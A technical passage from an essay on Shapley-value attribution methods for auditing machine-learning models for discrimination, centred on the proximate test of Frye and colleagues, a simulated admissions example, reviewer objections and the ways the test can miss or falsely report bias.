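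The direct part gives the model the new value while the other features stay distributed as before. The indirect part lets the other features respond. For the man in department 1, revealing sex first raises the average under Model 2 from 0.45 to 0.50 directly, and then from 0.50 to 0.62 because men tend to choose department 1. That is 0.05 direct and 0.12 indirect. If department comes first, sex has a direct part of 0.05 and no indirect part. With equal weighting, its share of 0.11 therefore consists of 0.05 direct and 0.06 indirect. (The natural direct and indirect effects of mediation analysis are a different measure, which compares two values of a cause, such as man and woman, instead of a known value with an unknown one.)

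Marginal shares have no indirect part at all, since the other features never respond. To show what difference this makes, Heskes and colleagues compare four ways in which two features might come to be correlated:

- Chain: $X_1$ influences $X_2$, as the season influences the temperature.
- Fork: $X_2$ influences $X_1$.
- Confounder: a hidden common cause influences both, as a genetic predisposition might lead to both obesity and sleep apnoea.
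- Cycle: each influences the other, which an ordinary causal graph does not allow.

The data look the same in all four cases. Both features average zero, and the expected value of $X_2$ given $x_1$ is $\alpha x_1$. The model, $f = \beta x_2$, uses only the second feature. The shares follow one of three patterns under every method.

| Pattern | Share of $X_1$ (all indirect) | Share of $X_2$ (all direct) |
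|---|---|---|
| D, direct effects only | $0$ | $\beta x_2$ |
| E, evenly split | $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\beta x_1$ | $\beta x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\beta x_1$ |
| R, root cause | $\alpha\beta x_1$ | $\beta x_2 - \alpha\beta x_1$ |

Model 1, which predicts $0.2 + 0.4D$ and ignores sex, fits this description once we subtract the means, with $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $x_1 = x_2 = 0.5$ for the man in department 1. Pattern D gives 0 to sex and 0.20 to department, pattern E gives 0.06 and 0.14, and pattern R gives 0.12 and 0.08. The pattern depends on the average, the weighting and the causal structure:

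| Average and weighting | Chain | Fork | Confounder | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | D | D | D | D |
| Conditional, equal | E | E | E | E |
| Conditional, distal | R | D | E | E |
| Interventional, equal | E | D | D | E |
| Interventional, distal | R | D | D | E |

Marginal shares and equally weighted conditional shares cannot distinguish the four structures. The distal weighting with conditional averages, which Frye and colleagues use, works for the chain and the fork but not for the confounder, where it gives $X_1$ half of the shared credit even though changing $X_1$ would change neither $X_2$ nor the prediction. This error could easily occur in a study of discrimination. Religion and neighbourhood, for example, may be correlated because both depend on where a person's family comes from. Conditional averages would then give religion credit for the predictions of a model that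 uses only neighbourhood, while marginal and interventional averages would give it none.

Heskes and colleagues defend their approach with a real example of a causal chain, from season to temperature to the number of bicycles rented per day in Washington, D.C. On October 10 and December 3, 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius, and their model predicted similar numbers of rentals, 6,117 and 6,241. Marginal shares explain both predictions by temperature, in nearly the same way. But 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. The distal weighting emphasizes the season most, and equally weighted interventional shares fall in between. Heskes and colleagues consider the equally weighted shares the most natural, citing psychological work on how people judge causes, though they had not yet asked users.

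They also found a weakness in unequal weighting. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent, evenly distributed binary features is 1, and 0 otherwise. When the output is 1, the credit to divide is 0.5, and equal weighting gives each feature 0.25. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second, the distal shares become 0 and 0.5, even though the data and the model are unchanged. This happens with all three averages, because they are the same when features are independent. An analyst who is unsure whether an arrow belongs in the graph should therefore calculate the shares both with and without it.

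Interventional averages require more from the analyst than the other two, but Heskes and colleagues do not require a complete causal graph. The analyst can group the features, put the groups in causal order, and decide for each group whether its internal correlations come from hidden common causes or from mutual influence. Putting all features in one group gives the marginal average if the correlations come from hidden common causes, and the conditional average if they come from mutual influence. Reading either of these simpler averages as an effect in the world therefore means making a causal assumption, and neither assumption is plausible for sex and department choice.

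### What a zero for the sensitive attribute establishes

Developers often leave the sensitive attribute out of a model's inputs. Its marginal share is then zero for every person, in every order and whatever the data look like. The proof takes one line. If $f$ does not depend on the attribute $A$, then

$$v(S \cup \{A\}) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})] = v(S)$$

for every $S$, so revealing $A$ never moves the average. Under Model 1, sex has a marginal share of zero, although the average prediction is 0.52 for men and 0.28 for women. It would still be zero if every man chose department 1 and every woman department 2.

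Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that SHAP uses marginal averages by default. If an auditor adds sex to the list of features, runs SHAP on Model 1 and gets a value of zero for sex, the auditor has learned only that sex is not an input.

Some researchers have nevertheless taken a small share as evidence of fairness. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) proposed treating an average absolute share near zero as a sign of demographic parity, which means that predictions have the same distribution in every group. This works in one setting, a linear model with independent features. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) proves that in such a model the share of the protected feature is zero for everyone exactly when parity holds. But when features are independent, there are no mediators, and so none of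 the indirect influence that makes discrimination hard to find.

A share can also be close to zero when the attribute *is* an input. In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) trained a neural network on census income data with race among its features. The average SHAP importance of race was 0.010, compared with 0.891 for education. Yet the ratio between racial groups' rates of high-income predictions was 0.564, where 1 would mean parity. They suggest that race affected the predictions through correlated features. That is a reasonable guess, but the two numbers cannot confirm it, because a correlation between race and education could produce the same gap whatever caused the correlation.

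Conditional averages would expose the gap in Model 1, where sex has a distal share of 0.12. They do not solve the problem in general, as a counterexample by Mougan and colleagues shows. Let $X_1$ be −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, let the protected feature be $X_2 = X_1^2$, and let the model be $\beta_0 + \beta_1 X_1$ with $\beta_1 \neq 0$. There are two groups, one with $X_2 = 1$ and one with $X_2 = 4$. The marginal share of $X_2$ is zero because the model does not use it. With conditional averages and equal weighting, its share is

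$$\frac{\beta_1}{2}\,E[X_1 \mid X_2 = x_2],$$

and this is zero as well, because each group's positive and negative values cancel. The predictions still depend on the group. They are $\beta_0 \pm \beta_1$ in one and $\beta_0 \pm 2\beta_1$ in the other.

The two groups have the same average prediction and differ only in spread, but the spread matters because decisions usually involve a cutoff. If $\beta_1$ is positive and a university admits everyone with a prediction above $\beta_0 + 1.5\beta_1$, it admits half of one group and nobody from the other. Yet the share is zero whichever feature comes first. Using interventional averages does not help either, even if we reverse the causal story so that group membership determines the size of $X_1$ and its sign is random. Shapley values of this kind divide differences between averages, so they miss any influence that does not change the averages.

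Interventional shares can also be zero because positive and negative steps cancel. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, prove that a feature whose intervention never changes the average prediction gets a share of zero, and explain why the reverse does not follow. In the admissions example, suppose that Model 2 subtracted 0.12 for every man instead of adding 0.1. Revealing sex first would raise the man's average by 0.06, because men tend to choose the easier department, and revealing it last would lower the average by 0.06. The equally weighted share would be zero for every applicant. Yet the model would penalise men directly, and their average prediction would still be 0.40, against 0.28 for women. Raskutti and colleagues do not claim that such cancellation is common. An auditor can guard against it by reporting the distal and proximate shares separately.

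Mougan and colleagues conclude that auditors should look at the shares of all the other features too. They define equal treatment as the whole set of shares having the same distribution in every group. Since the shares add up to the prediction minus a constant, equal treatment guarantees demographic parity. The model in their counterexample violates parity, so it also violates equal treatment, even though the protected feature's share is zero.

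Parity does not guarantee equal treatment. One group might gain from its test scores and lose from its references, while the other group does the reverse and the totals are equal. Checking the features one by one is also not enough. Ferrara's thesis, which reprints the 2023 paper, has an example with two fair coins, where the model returns the first minus the second and the group depends on whether they match. Neither coin's share alone gives any information about the group, but the two shares together determine it.

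To test for equal treatment, Mougan and colleagues train a second model to guess a person's group from the shares. If it does better than chance on new data, the groups are not being treated equally. Model 1 would fail this test. With marginal averages, the share of department is 0.20 for applicants to department 1 and −0.20 for the rest, so guessing that applicants with the positive share are men is right 80 percent of the time. The test would therefore find a violation whenever men and women choose different departments and the model uses department, even if everyone agrees that department is a legitimate basis for the prediction.

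## The proximate test for unresolved discrimination

A test that accepts some mediators and rejects others needs a list of the accepted ones. Kilbertus and colleagues included such a list in their definition of unresolved discrimination, and Frye and colleagues used proximate attribution to test for it.

### The definition

A resolving variable is a mediator through which people accept the sensitive attribute's influence as non-discriminatory. It blocks a directed path if it lies between the path's two ends. Kilbertus and colleagues say that a variable exhibits unresolved discrimination if it is not a resolving variable and no resolving variable blocks at least one of the directed paths to it from the sensitive attribute.

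The variable of interest is usually the prediction. In the admissions example, model 1 has a single path from sex to the prediction, through department, so it is free of unresolved discrimination if and only if department is a resolving variable. Model 2 also has a direct arrow from sex to the prediction. No variable mediates that path, so model 2 has unresolved discrimination whichever variables the analyst accepts as resolving.

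The definition treats every path as suspect until someone justifies it, which Kilbertus and colleagues call the skeptic viewpoint. They also describe the opposite approach, which allows every path except those through a proxy. If there are no resolving variables, the definition allows no directed path from sex to the prediction. This is a causal counterpart of demographic parity, although sex and the prediction could still be correlated through a common cause. If the only resolving variable is the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan, the result is a causal counterpart of equalized odds, which requires predictions to be unrelated to the sensitive attribute among people with the same outcome.

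A path either exists or doesn't, so a one-point bonus for men counts as unresolved discrimination just as a ten-point bonus does. The proximate test produces a number instead of a yes or no.

### The procedure

Frye and colleagues present their method as "an unambiguous test for unfair discrimination". It has five steps:

1. Name the sensitive attributes and the resolving variables.
2. Keep only the orders that reveal every resolving variable before any sensitive attribute. The other features can come anywhere.
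3. For each person, record how far the conditional average prediction moves when the sensitive attribute becomes known, and average this over the permitted orders.
4. Average the results over everyone in the data.
5. Check whether the value left for the sensitive attribute is zero.

If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of resolving variables and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of sensitive attributes, the weights are

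$$w(\pi) \propto \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi(r) < \pi(a) \text{ for all } r \in \mathcal{R} \text{ and } a \in \mathcal{A},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A value of zero means that the sensitive attribute adds nothing once the resolving variables are known. In the admissions example, with department as the resolving variable, the man in department 1 gets a value of zero for sex under model 1 and 0.02 under model 2.

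This weighting is looser than the full proximate weighting, which reveals all known effects before their causes. With sex, department and a test score as features, and department as the resolving variable, it permits three of the six orders, and the test score comes before sex in two of them. If sex influences a feature that nobody has accepted as resolving, that feature can receive attribution that should count against the model, which is one source of the test's errors.

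If the analyst names no resolving variables, every order is permitted and the test becomes the ordinary Shapley value with conditional averages. Sex then gets 0.06 for the same man under model 1. This is sensible because the analyst has not accepted the path through department.

*shapr* (2025) describes an R and Python package that computes asymmetric Shapley values from a causal ordering the user supplies. To run the test with it, the user would have to enter department before sex, the reverse of the true causal order.

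### What the global value measures

In step 4, Frye and colleagues measure the accuracy that the model gains from a feature, as in their census experiment, rather than averaging the feature's shares of each applicant's predicted chance of admission. So if the university refused an applicant, they explain the predicted chance of refusal.

Suppose the university admits applicants at exactly the rates that model 2 predicts. The baseline accuracy is 0.505. Revealing department raises it by 0.1058, and revealing sex afterwards raises it by another 0.0032. The global value of sex is thus about a third of a percentage point, although every man has a bonus of ten points. In general, for a model of the form $a + bD + cM$ whose predictions match the real admission rates, it is

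$$2c^2\,E\big[\mathrm{Var}(M \mid D)\big].$$

The variance of $M$ within each department is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the global value is 2 × 0.01 × 0.16 = 0.0032. Because the formula squares $c$, a penalty of 0.1 for every man would produce the same value as a bonus of 0.1. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the global value whether the model disadvantages men or women. Squaring also makes small effects look even smaller, since halving the bonus divides the value by four.

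Averaging the shares of the predicted chance of admission would not help, because the result is always zero. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, prove this for conditional averages. Whatever features are known, the conditional average prediction has the same mean over the whole population, so no step can raise or lower that mean. The proximate values of sex under model 2 show how the shares cancel:

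| Applicant | Share of all applicants | Value of sex |
|---|---|---|
| Man, department 1 | 40% | +0.02 |
| Woman, department 1 | 10% | −0.08 |
| Man, department 2 | 10% | +0.08 |
| Woman, department 2 | 40% | −0.02 |

The average over all applicants is zero, but +0.032 for men and −0.032 for women. An auditor who wants to know which sex is disadvantaged should therefore report the values for each sex separately, preferably within departments, where the values for men and women differ by the full bonus of 0.10.

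Much software averages absolute values instead, which avoids the cancellation but loses the direction. Kelen and colleagues object that this average has no theoretical foundation. They propose measuring how much each feature reduces the outcome's unexplained variance. When a model's probabilities match the real rates, Frye and colleagues' accuracy gain is twice this reduction, so neither measure shows who is disadvantaged.

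Accuracy also depends on the records used for the audit. If the committee ignored sex and admitted people at model 1's rates, the global value of sex under model 2 would be exactly zero, because the bonus for men would not help predict the committee's decisions. The values in the table would not change.

### The synthetic admissions experiment

Frye and colleagues tried the test on two artificial sets of applicants, one "fair" and one "unfair". Both record each applicant's sex, department, test score and admission decision. In the unfair data, some applicants also have an unrecorded referral. Men at the university recommend men more often than they recommend women, so male applicants are twice as likely as female applicants to have a referral.

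| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants | 50% | 50% |
| Apply to the department coded 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Have a referral (unfair data only) | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Test scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for both sexes. Let $T$ be the test score, let $K$ be 1 for the department that most women choose and 0 for the other, and let $L$ be 1 for an applicant with a referral. The paper's appendix gives the chances of admission as

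$$\text{fair: } \sigma(T + 2K - 1), \qquad\qquad \text{unfair: } \sigma(T + 2K + 2L - 2),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

According to the paper, the university admitted 62 percent of men and 38 percent of women in the fair data, and 64 percent of men and 36 percent of women in the unfair data. An auditor could hardly use these totals to tell the two datasets apart. In the fair data, the whole gap comes from women applying to the more competitive department.

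The researchers trained a small neural network with two hidden layers of 10 units on each data set to predict the decisions. They used three quarters of the applicants for training and tested the networks on the rest, where accuracy was 73.6 percent for the fair data and 73.2 percent for the unfair data. Neither network had access to the referrals. The researchers computed the global values with department as the resolving variable and sex as the sensitive attribute. They used another neural network to fill in the unrevealed features and averaged over a million random samples.

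The value of sex vanished for the fair data and was clearly above zero for the unfair data. This is because men are more likely than women to have a referral, among applicants to the same department with the same test score. An applicant's sex therefore helps to predict the decision, and a network without access to referrals learns to use sex instead. The university favoured people with referrals, but the network trained on its decisions favours men, including those without a referral.

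The test has to detect a small difference. For a network that had learned the true admission probabilities, the value of sex would be zero in the fair data and about 0.0045 in the unfair data, or less than half a percentage point of accuracy. Equal weighting with conditional averages would give sex a value of about 0.014 in the *fair* data, three times its value under the test in the unfair data. Frye and colleagues are right that values computed this way cannot show whether the process is unfair.

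### An error in the printed formula

The formula for the fair data does not match the paper's description. Since $2K$ adds to the chance of admission, the department that most women choose is the easier one. It admits about 70 percent of its applicants, and the other admits about 30 percent. The admission rates should then be

$$\text{women: } 0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.62, \qquad \text{men: } 0.2 \times 0.70 + 0.8 \times 0.30 = 0.38,$$

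which is the reverse of what the paper reports. The formula for the unfair data has the same problem.

Replacing $2K$ with $2(1-K)$ in both formulas makes the department that most women choose the harder one. Swapping the 80 and 20 percent in the application rates would have the same effect.

| | Fair: men | Fair: women | Unfair: men | Unfair: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in the paper | 62% | 38% | 64% | 36% |
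| Formula as printed | 38% | 62% | 45% | 55% |
| Formula with the departments reversed | 62% | 38% | 66% | 34% |

The correction reproduces the fair rates and comes within two percentage points of the unfair ones. In a simulation with about a thousand applicants of each sex, chance could explain the remaining difference. Swapping the codes for men and women would also repair the fair data, but it would give most of the referrals to women. Men's admission rate in the unfair data would then be only about 55 percent.

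The networks' accuracy suggests that the mistake is in the appendix and not in the experiment. Under the printed formula for the unfair data, even a perfect model of the recorded features would predict only about 69 percent of decisions correctly. With the departments reversed, the limit rises to about 73 percent, which agrees with the reported 73.2. (For the fair data the limit is about 73.5 percent either way.)

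The error does not change the conclusion. In both versions of the fair data, admission depends only on department and test score, so sex adds nothing once department is known. In both versions of the unfair data, sex carries information about the hidden referral. The value of sex for a perfect network is the same in both unfair versions, about 0.0045, because reversing the departments does not change the mix of men and women in each department or the average advantage of men within it.

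### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper by Frye and colleagues in 2020, published the reviews with it. The area chair, who summarized them, called the paper "very original and timely" but reported a heated discussion. Several objections concerned the fairness test.

One reviewer pointed out that the paper puts sex before the features it influences in the census experiment but after department in the admissions experiment, which reverses the causal order. The reviewer asked whether keeping the causal order would change the result, and it would. With sex revealed before department, a perfect network would give sex a value of about 0.028 in the fair data, and the test would wrongly report unresolved discrimination.

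The researchers replied that the test has to use the causal structure in reverse to find out whether a resolving variable carries the influence of the sensitive attribute. They promised to mention earlier in the paper that reversed orders can be useful. The area chair still listed the lack of a rule for choosing between the two orders as an unaddressed concern.

A better reply is that the order of revealing features determines what the value measures, without implying anything about what causes what. Revealing sex first measures how much sex matters in total, while revealing it after department measures how much it matters beyond department. Kelen and colleagues come close to supplying the missing rule. They recommend the distal order for finding the root cause of a problem, such as a badly configured base station that slows down a mobile network. For detecting discrimination, they suggest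 the proximate order, which credits mediators such as education and income. For the fairness test, the rule follows from the definition of unresolved discrimination, because the analyst wants to know what remains after setting aside the accepted influences. This answers the objection for the test but leaves open which order to use when an analyst only wants to explain a model.

Another reviewer found the test's definition of fairness implicit and unsatisfactory. In the experiment, a process seemed to count as fair if sex had no direct effect, meaning no influence except through other recorded variables. Under that definition, a university could make any discrimination count as fair by recording the variable that carries it.

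The researchers answered that the test accepts only influence through variables that the analyst has named as resolving. The experiment could not show this difference, because department was both the only recorded mediator and the resolving variable. If the records had included the referrals, and a network had used them and ignored sex, then sex would have had no direct effect on the prediction. The test would still have given sex some credit, from the orders that reveal it after department and before the referral. The reply is therefore correct, but the difficulty is now in choosing the resolving variables, and the test does not determine who should choose them.

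The same reviewer asked why anyone should prefer this test to existing causal measures of fairness. Kilbertus and colleagues, for example, had already shown how to remove unresolved discrimination from a linear model. Suppose that a university also uses an interview score $X$, which sex $M$ and department $D$ both influence:

$$X = \alpha M + \beta D + \text{noise}, \qquad\qquad \text{prediction} = \lambda_D D + \lambda_X X + \lambda_M M.$$

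Sex influences the prediction by $\lambda_X \alpha + \lambda_M$ through paths that bypass department, so a developer can remove this influence by setting $\lambda_M = -\lambda_X \alpha$. The model then uses sex to correct for the unfair part of the interview score. If sex is not available as an input, the obvious remedy is to drop the interview score, but this also removes the legitimate influence that reaches the score through department. Both remedies require a correct causal graph, and the first also requires knowing $\alpha$.

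The best defence of the test is that it asks for less. An analyst has to name the sensitive attributes and the resolving variables, but does not have to draw the rest of the graph. Other causal measures are often impossible to compute from the available data:

- Counterfactual fairness asks whether a particular person would have received the same decision as a member of another group. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) proves that data on past decisions can never determine the measures behind it, even if the causal graph is completely known and there are no hidden common causes.
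- Path-specific measures isolate the influence that travels along chosen paths. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) explains that computing them for the Berkeley data generally requires a correct causal model in which the unrecorded influences on different variables are independent. It also finds that two earlier analyses of census income data do not meet the conditions that would guarantee a valid result.
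- Kilbertus and colleagues' own criterion needs a valid causal graph, which *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) names as the main limit on its use in practice.

Using conditional averages limits the test, because it then relies only on the data, the model's predictions and the list of resolving variables. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion of this kind can always determine whether a predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination. Their proof compares two situations with the same features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, where $X_1$ is the resolving variable. In one, sex influences $X_1$, and the best predictor of the outcome is $X_1$. In the other, the best predictor is the sum of sex and $X_2$, and $X_1$ happens to equal that sum. The second predictor uses sex directly and the first does not, but the data and the predictions are identical. The proximate test would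 give sex a value of zero in both, because knowing $X_1$ is enough to know the prediction.

Another reviewer asked whether existing attribution methods could already distinguish the two networks. Frye and colleagues say that equally weighted Shapley values could not, because both networks vary with all three features. This argument is good for conditional averages but weak for marginal averages. A well-trained network for the fair data would hardly use sex, so the marginal value for sex would be close to zero. The network for the unfair data does use sex, so the value would be larger. The experiment therefore does not show that the new test is necessary.

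The test has a clearer advantage when a developer has removed sex from the inputs. The marginal value of sex is then always zero, but the proximate test can still detect the influence of sex through a recorded feature, such as a referral, that nobody has accepted as resolving. Frye and colleagues do not suggest that passing the test is sufficient. They warn regulators against approving an algorithm just because it comes with an explanation, and they want an expert in the field to check any causal assumptions before an analyst uses them.

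## When the test misses discrimination or reports it falsely

The proximate test can miss a model that favours men or flag one that ignores sex. Most of these errors can be corrected, but usually only by an auditor who knows more about the causal relationships in the data than the test requires.

### A small value for a large bonus

Under model 2, with department as the resolving variable, an applicant's value for sex is the bonus of 0.1 multiplied by the difference between $M$ and the share of men in the department. Its mean size, ignoring the sign, is 0.1 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032, less than a third of the bonus. It shrinks further as the departments become more segregated:

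| Men in department 1, women in department 2 | Mean size of the value of sex | Global value of sex | Difference between men and women in the same department |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.050 | 0.0050 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.032 | 0.0032 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |

At 99 percent, department predicts sex so well that learning sex afterwards adds very little for most people. A man in department 1 has a value of only 0.001. The few exceptions have values further from zero, such as −0.099 for a woman in department 1. Subtracting the women's average from the men's within each department recovers the full 0.10 bonus, but this comparison can depend on very few people. If 10,000 people applied, only 50 of those in department 1 would be women.

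If the segregation were complete, every value would be zero, and no department would have both men and women to compare. The auditor would then have to change the "sex" entry in the model's input and leave the department alone, as the marginal average does. That gives every man 0.05 and every woman −0.05, however segregated the departments are. The training data include no women in department 1, so the model's prediction for a woman there may be arbitrary, but the first woman to apply would still get that prediction.

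Segregation also makes it harder for a training algorithm to separate the effects of sex and department. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), when a proxy for a sensitive attribute is closely correlated with another feature that is about equally important, auditing a single model with SHAP is about as reliable as flipping a coin. Two auditors who train the same kind of model on the same data with different random seeds may disagree about whether it relies on the sensitive attribute. The paper proposes training many models and combining their attributions. This is a good way to study a training procedure, but an auditor still has to examine the particular model applied to applicants, because it may use sex more or less than the average model does.

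The global value also depends on the recorded decisions, and a short calculation shows how. Suppose the committee gives every man a bonus of $g$ and the model gives every man a bonus of $c$. If the committee admits an applicant with probability $p$, and revealing sex raises the predicted chance of admission by $\Delta$, then the predicted chance of the recorded decision rises by $\Delta$ with probability $p$ and falls by $\Delta$ otherwise. The average change is $(2p - 1)\Delta$, and averaging over all applicants gives

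$$2\,c\,g\,E\big[\mathrm{Var}(M \mid D)\big].$$

With both bonuses at 0.1, the global value is 0.0032. It is exactly zero if the committee ignored sex, and −0.0032 if the committee favoured women by 0.1. If an auditor replaced biased records with fair ones, perhaps from a panel that judged the applications without knowing anyone's sex, the test would therefore not detect the model's bias.

For models that predict probabilities, Kelen and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by taking the model's own output as the target and measuring how much of its variance each feature explains. For model 2, sex explains 0.01 × 0.16 = 0.0016 after department, regardless of what the committee did. This number is still small and doesn't show which sex the model favors, so the comparison within departments is more useful.

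### Removing sex from the inputs

Suppose the university removes sex from the inputs and trains a new model on decisions made at model 2's rates. The best prediction from department alone is the average of model 2's predictions in that department, which is 0.68 for department 1 and 0.22 for department 2. The new model is therefore

$$f_3 = 0.22 + 0.46\,D.$$

The proximate value of sex is now zero for everyone, because the department fully determines the prediction. But the average prediction is 0.588 for men and 0.312 for women, a gap of 0.276. Department choice accounts for 0.24 of this gap, which was the entire gap under model 1. The other 0.036 is left over from the bonus for men, which the new model has turned into a bonus for the department that most men choose.

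With equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers of applicants to the two departments, removing sex from the inputs still leaves $c\,(p - q)^2$ of a bonus of $c$ in the gap, where $p$ and $q$ are the shares of men and women who apply to department 1. Removing sex therefore reduces the gap least when the departments are most segregated. If 99 percent of men apply to one department and 99 percent of women to the other, 0.096 of the original 0.1 remains.

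The test misses this because a list of resolving variables says only whether sex may influence the prediction through department, and not how much. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, call the problem induced discrimination. They define it as a change in the influence of a feature associated with the sensitive attribute, compared with a process free of discrimination. In their example, some loan clerks set the interest rate at

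$$y = \beta_0 - x_1 - z,$$

where $x_1$ is the applicant's relative salary and $z$ is positive for white applicants and negative for others. If race is removed before training, the model learns $\beta_0 - x_1 - r x_2$ instead. Here $x_2$ describes the wealth of the applicant's zip code, and $r$ is its correlation with race. The fair clerks never looked at the zip code, and neither did the discriminating ones.

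As a remedy, Grabowicz and colleagues propose training the model *with* the sensitive attribute and then averaging its predictions over the groups, weighted by each group's share of the population. For model 2 this gives 0.2 + 0.4*D* + 0.1 × 0.5, which restores the original weight of department.

| Model | Prediction | Gap between men and women | Proximate value of sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with sex | 0.20 + 0.40*D* + 0.10*M* | 0.340 | ±0.02 or ±0.08 |
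| Trained without sex | 0.22 + 0.46*D* | 0.276 | 0 |
| Trained with sex, then averaged | 0.25 + 0.40*D* | 0.240 | 0 |

Grabowicz and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which two ordinary features and a sensitive attribute all influenced the outcome. As they raised the correlation between one feature and the sensitive attribute, that feature's influence grew in a model trained without the attribute. Its influence stayed the same in the averaged model, which also had a smaller gap between the groups.

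Fairness methods can also induce discrimination. In simulated data where only one feature was relevant and nobody had discriminated, some existing methods that train a model under a fairness constraint began to use the irrelevant feature, and used it more as its correlation with the sensitive attribute increased. This let them rely more on the relevant feature and still satisfy the constraint.

An auditor can look for induced discrimination by training one model with sex and one without, and comparing the weight of department in the two. Screening features for their correlation with sex is not enough, because department is equally correlated with sex in all three models in the table. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) reports that institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables and that it is unclear where to set the thresholds, but better thresholds would not help here.

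A change in a feature's weight does not prove that the original decisions were biased, either. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) points out that a model can acquire a bias from fair decisions if the records omit something relevant. Suppose the committee ignores sex but adds 0.2 for an advanced mathematics course, taken by 90 percent of men and 40 percent of women in each department. If the records omit the course, a model trained on sex and department will learn 0.28 + 0.4*D* + 0.1*M*. The bonus for men looks the same as the one in model 2. As before, dropping sex raises the weight of department to 0.46, and finding the reason would require a record of who took the course.

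### Mediators that absorb the credit

Now suppose the university uses model 1, which ignores sex, but nobody accepts department choice as a legitimate reason for the gap. For a man in department 1, the influence of sex through department is 0.12, which is his distal share. The test should report this amount.

Suppose also that the analyst names one resolving variable, and that it is irrelevant. It might be whether the applicant applied by post or online, which is unrelated to everything else and which the model does not use. The test requires this variable to come before sex but lets department come anywhere, so three orders are possible:

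| Order | Value of sex |
|---|---|
| Form of application, sex, department | 0.12 |
| Form of application, department, sex | 0 |
| Department, form of application, sex | 0 |
| Average | 0.04 |

The test attributes two-thirds of the influence to department, which nobody accepted. Without any resolving variable the value would have been 0.06, so adding an irrelevant one to the list has made the model look fairer. With $k$ irrelevant resolving variables the value is $0.12/(k+2)$, or 0.01 if there are ten. A developer could therefore lower an unwelcome value by adding irrelevant variables to the list.

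This error can hide discrimination that happened long before the decision. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (Traag and Waltman, 2022) gives an example in which gender affects how much researchers publish, and publications affect their faculty positions. Traag and Waltman treat the effect of gender on publications as unjustified, which makes the positions unfair even if rewarding publications is justified. If an auditor of a hiring model agreed with them but allowed publications to come before gender, publications would get much of the credit that should go to gender and count against the model.

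The remedy is to reveal the resolving variables first, then the sensitive attribute, and the remaining mediators last. In the example, this leaves only the first order in the table, and sex gets the full 0.12. But the analyst has to decide which other features sex influences. A feature correlated with the sensitive attribute for some other reason should come before it. Otherwise, the sensitive attribute gets credit for a correlation it did not cause.

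Even in this order, influences along different paths can cancel. Take the model

$$f = 0.3 + 0.4\,D - 0.24\,M,$$

which penalises men by exactly enough to offset their preference for department 1. Men and women both have an average prediction of 0.38, and revealing sex before department changes nothing. If department is not a resolving variable, sex still influences the prediction along two unresolved paths. Whether the zero is an error is debatable, because the method of Kilbertus and colleagues for removing unresolved discrimination relies on this kind of cancellation. An auditor can avoid the question by reporting both parts, which for a man are −0.12 directly and +0.12 through department.

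### A false alarm from a common effect

Suppose half of the applicants are men, and half of each sex has a good school record. All the men take a preparatory course, but women take it only if they have a good record. The model predicts 0.3 + 0.4*X*, where *X* is 1 for a good record and 0 otherwise. Sex influences neither the record nor the prediction, and the average prediction is 0.5 for both men and women.

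The analyst accepts the course as a resolving variable and reveals it first. Three equally common groups take the course: men with a good record, men without one, and women with a good record. Two-thirds of the people on the course have a good record, so their average prediction is 0.3 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.567. Every woman on the course has a good record, so revealing that the applicant is a woman raises the average to 0.7. Sex gets a value of 0.133, although it has no effect on the model's prediction.

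| Applicant | Share of all applicants | After the course is revealed | After sex is revealed | Value of sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who took the course | 25% | 0.567 | 0.700 | +0.133 |
| Man | 50% | 0.567 | 0.500 | −0.067 |
| Woman who did not take it | 25% | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |

Sex and school record both affect whether someone takes the course, so learning that someone took it makes the two dependent. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, calls this "explaining away".

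The table shows the order in which the school record comes last. The test also permits two orders in which the record comes before sex, and the value of sex is zero in both, so the woman's average value is 0.044. If the university admits applicants at the rates the model predicts, the global value of sex is about 0.0044. This is higher than the 0.0032 for model 2, so the test gives a worse result to a model that ignores sex than to one that adds ten points for every man.

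One remedy is to reveal the school record before sex, because sex does not influence it. An auditor who mistakes the record for a mediator and, following the previous remedy, reveals it last makes the false alarm three times as large. The other remedy is to use interventional averages. Assigning someone to the course gives no information about their school record, so the average is 0.5 both before and after sex is revealed. Both remedies depend on knowing that sex does not influence the record.

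Interventional averages are especially useful when a resolving variable is both a mediator and a common effect, as department choice would be if it also depended on where applicants live. Leaving such a variable off the list of resolving variables means that an accepted influence counts against the model, but including it and using conditional averages can introduce a spurious influence.

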